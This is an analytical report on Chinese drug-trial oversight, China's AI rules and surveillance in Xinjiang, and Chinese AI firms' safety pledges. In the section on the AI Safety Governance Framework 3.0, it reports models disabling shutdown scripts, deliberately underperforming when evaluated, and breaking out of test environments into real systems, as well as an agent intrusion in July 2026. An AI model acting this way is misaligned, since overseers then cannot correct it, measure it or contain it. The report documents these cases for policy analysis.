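Foreign inspectors cannot always check trial sites themselves. In November 2026 the congressional Select Committee on the CCP publicised a book excerpt under the title *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*. The committee is a persistent critic of Beijing and the title concerns a single site, but the claim, if correct, adds to the doubts about oversight of military hospitals.

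### The sintilimab vote

The best-known American decision on a Chinese trial was about sintilimab, an immunotherapy (a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours), and did not concern fraud. The Chinese company Innovent and the American company Eli Lilly tested sintilimab in 397 lung cancer patients, all in China. Patients given it with chemotherapy typically went 8.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.0 months for those given chemotherapy and a placebo.

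In February 2022 the FDA's panel of outside cancer experts voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run another trial to show that the results applied to American patients. In March the FDA declined to approve the drug.

The comparison treatment was a large part of the problem. American doctors were already giving such patients chemotherapy with another immunotherapy, pembrolizumab, which extended their lives. The trial could not show whether sintilimab was as good as this combination, and its main measure was the growth of the cancer rather than survival. FDA reviewers also questioned whether participants were told during the consent process about immunotherapies already known to prolong life.

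The Declaration of Helsinki generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. In the companies' defence, China had not approved pembrolizumab for these patients when the trial began in 2018, and those in the comparison group could switch to sintilimab if their cancer grew. But China approved pembrolizumab for this use in 2019, while the trial was still recruiting, and anyone deciding whether to join after that had good reason to want to know about the approval. The case therefore raises a concern about consent, though an American company shared responsibility for the application.

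### The Commission's warning and Operation TrialBlazer

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, the congressional body that had warned of genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers, reported that the United States had about three years to avoid falling behind China. It asked Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years, simplify regulation of familiar products and restrict business with Chinese suppliers that it considered a security risk. *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs* (2026), a BioSpace opinion piece, quotes the Commission's aim to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". By mid-2026, Republicans and Democrats had together taken up over 30 of the Commission's proposals. According to Mondaq, a Commission study also warned that the move of trials abroad could become effectively irreversible if it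 continued until 2028.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cited the Commission when it launched Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026. HHS notes that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials overtook America's in 2021, and that in 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39 per cent of the global total.

Chinese competition is not the only reason for the reforms. Cooley notes that by 2010, more than half of trial sites were already outside the United States. HHS also blames the FDA for never clearly explaining what data a first trial needs, a problem worth fixing even without Chinese competition. Officials argue that China is faster and that many American requirements do little for safety, not that China is winning by breaking ethical rules and that America must do the same. Whether a requirement does little for safety has to be judged separately for each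 proposed change.

### Protections and paperwork

The centrepiece, the Expedited IND Pilot, reduces paperwork and delay without removing any protections. Companies will prepare their applications with an outside research institution, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole file. FDA (2026) says it keeps full authority to stop a trial. National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* adds that the legal standards stay the same. Because the outside institution is the company's partner, its advice can't replace an independent review, which the FDA will still carry out. The FDA planned to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by 18 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026).

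The FDA is also considering a rule under which one ethics committee would review a trial for all the hospitals taking part. Most federally funded research already works this way. A second committee might occasionally notice something the first missed, but dozens of committees reading the same document would mostly duplicate each other's work.

The changes to manufacturing data are mostly about paperwork too. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) lists what the FDA no longer expects before a first trial, such as formal validation of the company's laboratory tests. Jake Becraft, head of the biotechnology company Strand Therapeutics, says in Fierce Biotech's *‘A concerted industry-government effort’* that current rules treat early drugs almost as if they were ready for sale, and that reaching a first trial cost his company more than $20 million. He stands to gain from lighter rules,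 but his point is reasonable, because a drug for a short trial need not last for years on a shelf. The FDA may also accept initial stability data that do not cover the whole trial. This is safe only if the company keeps testing the drug during the trial, because a drug that degrades can harm the people taking it.

Cutting animal tests can remove a safeguard. Companies have usually tested conventional drugs in two species before giving them to people. The FDA now wants to accept one species in some cases, and computer models or human cells in others. Animal tests do miss some dangers. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at far higher doses. But another animal study may be the only warning of harm from a new type of drug, even if it may add nothing for a well-understood type.

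In April 2026 the FDA asked Congress for a separate, optional pathway that would rely less on animal testing, and named China and Australia as competitors. DiSabatino (2026) notes in *What To Watch* that much depends on how the FDA defines adequate evidence. A new draft guideline on choosing the first dose recommends replacing extrapolation from animals with mathematical models of how the drug acts in the body, which could be safer if the models are good.

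Proposals in Congress go furthest. House appropriators encouraged the FDA to try an Australian system, in which a company notifies the regulator of a trial and an ethics committee does the main review. Senator Bill Cassidy proposed something similar for low-risk studies, and Representative Jake Auchincloss proposed oversight by approved third parties. If the FDA no longer examined the safety data before the first dose, participants would lose a safeguard, though a competent ethics committee could replace much of it. None of these proposals had become law by summer 2026.

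The department's inspector general has asked whether to relax anti-kickback rules so that companies can more easily cover participants' transport, childcare or lost time. Those rules exist mainly to prevent fraud against public health programmes. Paying expenses would help poorer patients take part, but large payments could tempt them to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

Other changes matter more to future patients than to early volunteers. The FDA has moved towards approving drugs on one large trial plus supporting evidence, rather than two large trials, which makes false results harder to catch. In October 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reported that the department was considering ending the traditional phased system. Early phases limit how many people take a drug before researchers know its main dangers, so abolishing them without a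 substitute would remove an important protection.

Congress is also trying to make Chinese trials less attractive. BioSpace reports that House appropriators raised the idea of banning Chinese data from IND applications. A ban would keep out unreliable data, but it could also force companies to repeat sound experiments on new volunteers. The FDA has proposed a milder measure, which would halve the application fee for drugs with a Phase 1 trial based in the United States.

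### Fair competition or risk to participants

China's speed looks like fair competition in trials that companies run under the drug regulator. The regulator reviews the safety data, an ethics committee must approve the trial, and the written standard is close to the international one. American legislators treat Australia as a model, even though its regulator, unlike China's, does not examine the study data beforehand. Chinese sites can also recruit two to three times faster than American ones because China has many patients who have not yet received treatment, and neither this nor the review process breaches Good Clinical Practice.

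The argument that participants bear the harm is strongest for investigator-initiated trials, which need approval only from committees inside the hospital before the first dose. Rapid recruitment can also be a warning sign. Some patients may have gone untreated because they could not afford treatment, and it is hard to refuse a trial when the only alternative is no treatment. HHS says that China makes companies commit to starting trials within 12 weeks of applying, which might pressure hospitals to hurry.

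How often this leads to harm is unknown. Because the death in the Shanghai gene-editing trial was not disclosed, the lack of known injuries is not much reassurance. The most useful figure would be the rate of serious injury among participants on each Chinese route, compared with the American rate for similar drugs. American officials have published detailed comparisons of how fast the two countries run trials, but their case for reform includes no such comparison of trial safety.

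## China's AI rules and the state's own surveillance

American officials see China's lighter regulation of early drug trials as a competitive advantage. In AI, however, China regulated several kinds of system before the United States or the European Union did. Its AI rules mainly apply to companies that offer AI to the public and place few limits on the police.

### Binding rules since 2022

The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies first regulated recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news or products a user sees. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not exploit data on their habits to charge them unfair prices. Delivery platforms must consider riders' pay and working hours when they use algorithms to assign orders. Companies must also promote "mainstream values" and, if their algorithm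 could sway public opinion, file a description of it with the regulator.

Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. Companies that offer tools for imitating a face or voice must verify who their users are, tell them to get the imitated person's consent, and label material that might mislead the public.

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. An earlier draft would have required training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could guarantee. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems that a company or institute does not offer to the public in China. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months until the rules were final, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August. The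 Chinese government was therefore willing to delay a commercially important technology, although its main worry was what chatbots would say.

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about AI-generated content.

On 2 April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on the ethics review of AI. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops that qualification. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. China's general rules on science ethics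 already required this second review for algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and for highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health.

An institution may pay an outside centre to do either review, but the same centre cannot do both for one project. Much still depends on standards that two government-linked institutes are planning. One of the institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is also considering opening a review centre, where it would apply standards it had helped to write.

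Eight days after the ethics measures, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. They cover only services that provide continuous emotional interaction, not tutoring bots or office assistants. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a companion service. The draft had required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. Under the final rules, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, thinks the agencies dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Chinese regulators, like Western ones, evidently make concessions to industry.

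### How a chatbot gets approved

Before a company in China applies to launch a chatbot, it has to assess the model against requirements that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out in February 2024.

The company first samples each source of training data and rejects any with more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful material. After collecting the data, its staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the goal of such standards as a "clean" dataset from which developers have removed all sensitive political content.

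The company also compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the chatbot, which must answer 90 per cent of them acceptably. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it is not supposed to answer. On another set, which includes harmless questions about Chinese history, politics and culture, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all would fail.

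The company sends its results, keywords and test questions to the provincial internet regulator, which runs its own tests on the chatbot before passing the file to Beijing. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services.

In its 2024 requirements, TC260 told developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no pass mark for any of these catastrophic risks. China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, also concentrate on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

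Still, Chinese officials could add tests for dangerous capabilities to this procedure without building a new system, whereas American regulators have no routine power to examine a chatbot before its launch. But the procedure applies to services offered to the public, so it would miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's official discussion of catastrophic risk is mostly in guidance. On 14 September 2026, TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, drafted under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). Nobody can be fined for ignoring the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), expects regulators to assess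 companies against it.

Earlier versions give some support to his view. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards only four months after the first framework, and that some of those standards, on labelling, were in force within a year. They compare the framework to voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to make its version binding much faster.

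In its first framework, in 2024, TC260 treated loss of control as a future possibility, writing that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 it added that AI could first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that some of this behaviour has already begun. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to get a better score. TC260 names no company, but the last description fits the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development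 could outrun human control. TC260 wants researchers to work towards agreed norms for catastrophic risks.

The detailed warning about chemical and biological weapons appeared in version 2.0, from 2025, which said terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and advised developers to exclude sensitive material on them from training data. The risks that TC260 presents as new in the preface to version 3.0 are automated cyberattacks, harm spreading from computers to the physical world, and self-improving AI. Biological risk remains on the official agenda, however. Four days before version 3.0 was released, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had raised concerns about AI in biology as well as loss of control.

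The largest additions in Version 3.0 cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning") compares the new appendix on agents to how a company manages employees. Each agent gets its own identity and only the access it needs. A person must approve high-risk actions, and when an agent is retired, its operator withdraws its credentials and shuts down anything still running. The framework also includes a five-level risk scale.

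Some of these measures may soon become compulsory. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by AI agents. China has also begun work on a mandatory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

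The framework also uses "safety" in the broad Chinese sense, which covers threats to ideological security and even foreign export controls. But the passages on deception and shutdown are too specific to be about censorship.

### What regulators punish

The Cyberspace Administration enforces AI rules largely through campaigns. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included unregistered chatbots, missing labels, and apps that generate nude images from ordinary photographs. Local offices also punish individual firms. In 2024, a district regulator in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generator for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content.

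These figures are evidence of frequent enforcement, but the regulator did not publish how many products it had inspected or how many had broken each rule, so nobody can work out how often companies comply. Fines under the algorithm rules are low, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, whereas the EU's AI Act allows up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. For a large Chinese company, having to take its product offline is a far greater threat than the fine.

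Sheehan and Singer conclude that China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and less to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. The approval tests support this conclusion, because a chatbot can fail over its political answers but the tests set no minimum for refusing to help with a biological weapon.

Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, has acknowledged part of the gap. He said in an interview with 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on"), that China still lacked routine professional testing of training data for contamination, of open-source components for backdoors, and of models' safety guardrails. AI Safety in China reports that a state-affiliated think tank also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the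 near term. That ranking predates the July 2026 intrusion, so opinion may have changed since.

### The general AI law

China still has no general AI law. The State Council planned to submit a draft in both 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Lawmakers have instead added AI provisions to existing laws. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers.

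In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described a regulator that was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and used the annual framework to keep its influence. The two sets of rules in April 2026 make that less true, but a general AI law does not look close. Two articles in state media that month argued against one as too rigid for a fast-changing technology. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

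Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have published their own draft AI rules. The shortest draft, from Nanjing University, would ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance" and restrict the government's use of AI, which existing rules barely limit. The ban would have a large gap, however, because other laws could make such surveillance lawful. The draft has no official status, but Chinese scholars can evidently propose limits on the state's use of AI in public.

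### The UNESCO Recommendation and Xinjiang

The UNESCO Recommendation that China endorsed in November 2021 includes a principle of proportionality, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The text makes no exception for governments, but it defines neither practice. A government could therefore claim that cameras meant to catch criminals are not mass surveillance, even if they record everyone.

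That defence fails for Xinjiang. Police there used a mobile app to enter data into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras and officers' visits to homes. Human Rights Watch, which published an analysis of the app in 2019, reverse-engineered it with Cure53, a German security firm, to see what information it requested and what it flagged for investigation. Officers recorded people's blood type and electricity use. The app flagged people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had stopped using their phones, and it searched phones for 51 network tools, including WhatsApp.

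A leaked police bulletin gives figures for detentions resulting from the app, which its code cannot show. During one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and arrested another 706.

The platform was mass surveillance by any ordinary reading, and the facial recognition cameras that fed it clearly are AI. Much of the platform itself seems to have used simple rules of the form "if a person does this, flag him", which some engineers would not call AI, but the UNESCO text covers systems that process data in ways resembling intelligent behaviour.

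The UN human rights office published an assessment in August 2022. Its staff interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the camps, and compared their accounts with Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked documents. They concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations, and that its arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. They described the surveillance as part of the same system. The office could not investigate freely in Xinjiang, and its assessment is not completely independent of earlier work by journalists and campaigners because it used some of the same documents. But its interviews are independent of that work and support the same conclusions.

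Later evidence suggests the police found little for all this effort. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that police in Ürümqi, the regional capital, had searched 1.2 million phones almost 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018, looking for files on a list of supposedly violent or terrorist material. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860, and many of the matching files were ordinary religious material.

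It is harder to establish what happens in Xinjiang now. China says it closed the camps in 2019. In 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised remained in place. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would warn police when Uyghurs travelled, by comparing transport bookings with police records. The request suggests that somebody expected officials to want such a system, though it doesn't show that one was built. If the surveillance of 2017 and 2018 continued past November 2021, when China joined the UNESCO norm, then China clearly broke it. The UN's 2024 statement makes it likely that the surveillance did continue, although outsiders cannot measure its present scale.

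### What the social credit system is

China has no national "social credit" system in which AI gives each of its 1.4 billion citizens a score, though foreign descriptions often say it does. Such a system would also breach the UNESCO norm. The State Council's 2014 plan for social credit covered several loosely connected projects, most of them meant to make companies and officials obey the law and pay their debts. Much of the system consists of government records and blacklists, and needs no AI.

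The blacklists can still be harsh. Courts blacklist people who fail to obey a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, and bar them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. By mid-2019 the authorities had blocked nearly 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets. People can dispute whether this is fair, but it does not involve an algorithm rating anyone's character.

Some of the confusion about China's social credit system comes from local experiments. The city of Rongcheng gave each resident 1,000 points, which officials raised for volunteering and lowered for offences such as traffic violations. Journalists also mistook Sesame Credit, a commercial customer rating run by an Alibaba affiliate, for a government programme. From late 2020 the central government placed limits on local authorities, including on penalties that had no legal basis.

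A scheme in Xinjiang, separate from the social credit system, fits the term social scoring much better. On a leaked form from Ürümqi, neighbourhood officials started residents at 100 points, took off 10 for being Uyghur and another 10 for praying every day, and used the total to judge whether they were trustworthy. Officials filled in the form by hand, so the UNESCO ban on social scoring with AI might not strictly apply, but the practice is what people fear from social scoring.

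### Rules for companies, exceptions for the police

Chinese law offers some protection against companies that misuse personal data. When a wildlife park in Hangzhou made visitors use facial recognition, a law professor named Guo Bing sued, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his data. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan, partly for illegally collecting passengers' facial data. No court or regulator is known to have taken similar action against the police in Xinjiang.

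The difference is partly in the law itself. The rules on generative AI cover services for the public, so they do not apply to a system that the police build for their own use. The ethics review measures could apply to a company that develops such a system, but not to the police who operate it. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does apply to state bodies, but it lets them process data to carry out their legal duties, and they need not inform people if that would interfere with those duties. If a state body breaks this law, its superiors order it to correct the problem.

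Enforcement is also weak. Human Rights Watch thought many, perhaps all, of the practices it found in Xinjiang violated Chinese law. A stricter AI law would change little there if no court or regulator could apply it to the police.

The Chinese government rejects this account. It dismissed the UN assessment as disinformation from anti-China forces, and says its cameras protect the public without targeting any ethnic group. It describes the camps as vocational centres that prevented terrorism, and says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2017. The threat was real, as attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming and 39 at a market in Ürümqi in 2014. But the absence of later attacks does not prove that police needed to search more than a million phones, and preventing terrorism does not explain why a resident should lose points for being Uyghur.

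Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September 2026 that China was improving its laws and ethics rules to prevent the misuse of AI (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). The rules support this claim for misuse by companies and their customers, but his reported remarks do not mention police surveillance.

### Western surveillance and the European ban

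Western governments also conduct mass surveillance. The US National Security Agency secretly collected the phone records of most Americans until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. A government privacy board later found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. British police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, according to the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates. Britain had endorsed the UNESCO text, so Britain also faces the question of what counts as mass surveillance.

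Some scoring systems in the West have caused serious harm. Dutch tax officials used software that rated benefit claims for fraud risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. They wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many of those parents fell into debt.

But none of these cases led to mass detention, and courts, legislators and regulators were able to stop or punish some of them, while Xinjiang lacks similar restraints. A federal appeals court ruled the American phone programme illegal in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal, and the national data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

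An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that American technology firms had also played a large part in designing and supplying Chinese surveillance. The US government had begun restricting this trade in 2019, when it put Chinese police bodies and companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime on an export blacklist because of abuses in Xinjiang. The restrictions put pressure on China but did not limit surveillance by American agencies.

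The European Union did restrain itself through its AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of life. The European Commission first proposed the ban only for public authorities, but the final law covers companies too. The Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition, with exceptions for serious crimes and terrorist threats, and it does not apply to national security.

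China served mainly as a warning in this debate. European politicians who supported the ban often pointed to Chinese social credit, but did not propose waiting for Beijing to give it up. They partly misunderstood the system, but the practice they banned would be harmful even if no country had adopted it. Europe also gave up little by banning it, since rating citizens' behaviour gives a country no obvious economic or military advantage.

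Facial recognition is different, because companies that sell it to governments can earn money and collect data to improve their products. A 2019 presentation prepared for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described mass surveillance as an ideal application for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. It listed the Chinese government's use of facial recognition among China's competitive advantages. The commission did not recommend copying China, and its 2021 final report called the country's use of AI for repression and surveillance a "chilling precedent".

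## Safety pledges by Chinese AI companies

China's approval tests for chatbots set no minimum standard on catastrophic risks, so the main norms on those risks have been voluntary promises by AI developers. In 2024, some Chinese companies made such promises under an international pledge, and more did so under a domestic one.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

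The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable. The company also had to explain how it would check whether a model had reached a threshold and what it would do then. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold.

Zhipu, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at first. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

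### The Chinese pledge

Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is a consortium that works under the guidance of the industry ministry. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was not on the first list, although it has since become one of China's leading developers.

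| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing risk | Appoint a leader and specialised teams for AI safety and security |
| Intolerable risks | Set thresholds for severe risks | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Have experts test models rigorously before release or update |
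| If safeguards fail | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Guard against data poisoning, encrypt user data, run regular penetration tests |
| Open-weight release | No specific clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Public information | Publish the framework and report on how the company applies it | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks |
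| Deadline | February 2025 | None |

Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the wording is similar and in places identical. The Chinese pledge is more detailed on protecting data and infrastructure.

The largest difference is that the Chinese pledge doesn't oblige a company to stop when it finds a serious danger. A signatory that discovered its model could help someone make a biological weapon would only have to manage the risk and inform the public about it under the pledge. The testing clause doesn't mention such dangers and gives priority to a model's reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in fields such as health care, finance and law. The pledge mentions loss of control only as a research topic, in a phrase about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Singer suggests that the drafters avoided red lines because the government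 wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Chinese pledge is hard to break because it sets no thresholds or deadline, but it could still lead to stricter rules. The same alliance worked on recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer writes that the government later used them as the basis for its binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

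### The dispute over "safety"

The Chinese title of the pledge uses the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Singer saw the pledge as part of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers. China Media Project rejected that reading because *anquan* has a political sense in Chinese regulation.

To support this objection, its researcher Alex Colville put politically sensitive questions to three Chinese chatbots. He asked them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. Alibaba's model named some but also praised official initiatives.

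These answers are evidence that the companies censor their chatbots, but not of how they understood the pledge. The pledge's text gives each side only limited support. A promise to prevent "unauthorized outputs" could easily cover censorship, but encrypting user data and testing servers for weaknesses have little to do with either political control or catastrophe. The consensus that Singer describes exists for procedures such as testing and documentation, but there is little of it on the severe risks that the Seoul commitments were meant to address.

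Chinese companies restated the pledge in Shanghai in July 2025, this time through the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers reports that the new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek did not join, for reasons that are unclear, but this did not cancel the pledge it had made in December.

### Who published a framework

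At least 12 companies worldwide had safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The early frameworks set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes.

In June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai was clearly in breach of the Seoul commitments, whose deadline had passed nearly sixteen months earlier. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed in Seoul, and the Chinese pledge does not require a framework, so they broke no promise by not publishing one.

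Western signatories also fell short, so Z.ai's failure was not unique to China. The French company Mistral had signed in Seoul, but the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. xAI had published one, but the institute found no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. However, the companies with the most developed frameworks were all American.

The closest Chinese equivalent is a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The companies' pledge has no such stopping rule, and no company has to follow the framework.

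The laboratory and Concordia also assessed Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results are dated because developers in both countries have since released much more capable models.

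### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on six subjects, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. One of them, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The scale ran from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Country | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
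|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States/Britain | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

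The leading American companies are well ahead of the Chinese ones, but nationality predicts little in the lower half of the table, where Z.ai and Alibaba outscored xAI and all three Chinese companies outscored Mistral. On current harms, which include privacy and performance on standard safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C-, better than Meta's D-. The Chinese companies did worst on questions close to the Seoul commitments, and all three got an F for risk assessment.

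A company's score on the index depends on its openness as well as its safety, because reviewers could grade only what companies had published or disclosed in the institute's survey. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. The effect may be small, since the scores of Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which did not, differ by only 0.01.

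The list of indicators also favours international initiatives. Companies can gain credit for the Seoul commitments, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a G7 reporting scheme, but the Chinese pledge of December 2024 is not on the list.

The institute writes that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment, so a company can gain credit for doing what the law requires. But the reviewers marked companies down for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, which they called "complete passivity". Relying on the law can be at least as good as making promises, because a company can back out of a promise more easily. Several Western developers, for example, weakened their pledges to pause. The reviewers' criticism is fair for catastrophic risks, however, because China's binding rules barely cover them.

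### Unpublished tests

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A company that publishes no results may have tested its model thoroughly, badly or not at all.

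The 3.6 per cent figure probably makes disclosure look rarer than it is for the most important models. The count includes 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's results towards its other versions, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Some of the models also predate both pledges. A more serious finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches.

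SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies may test their models privately. DeepSeek says it does, and a public document describes its safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal risk management. The description is general, so outsiders cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

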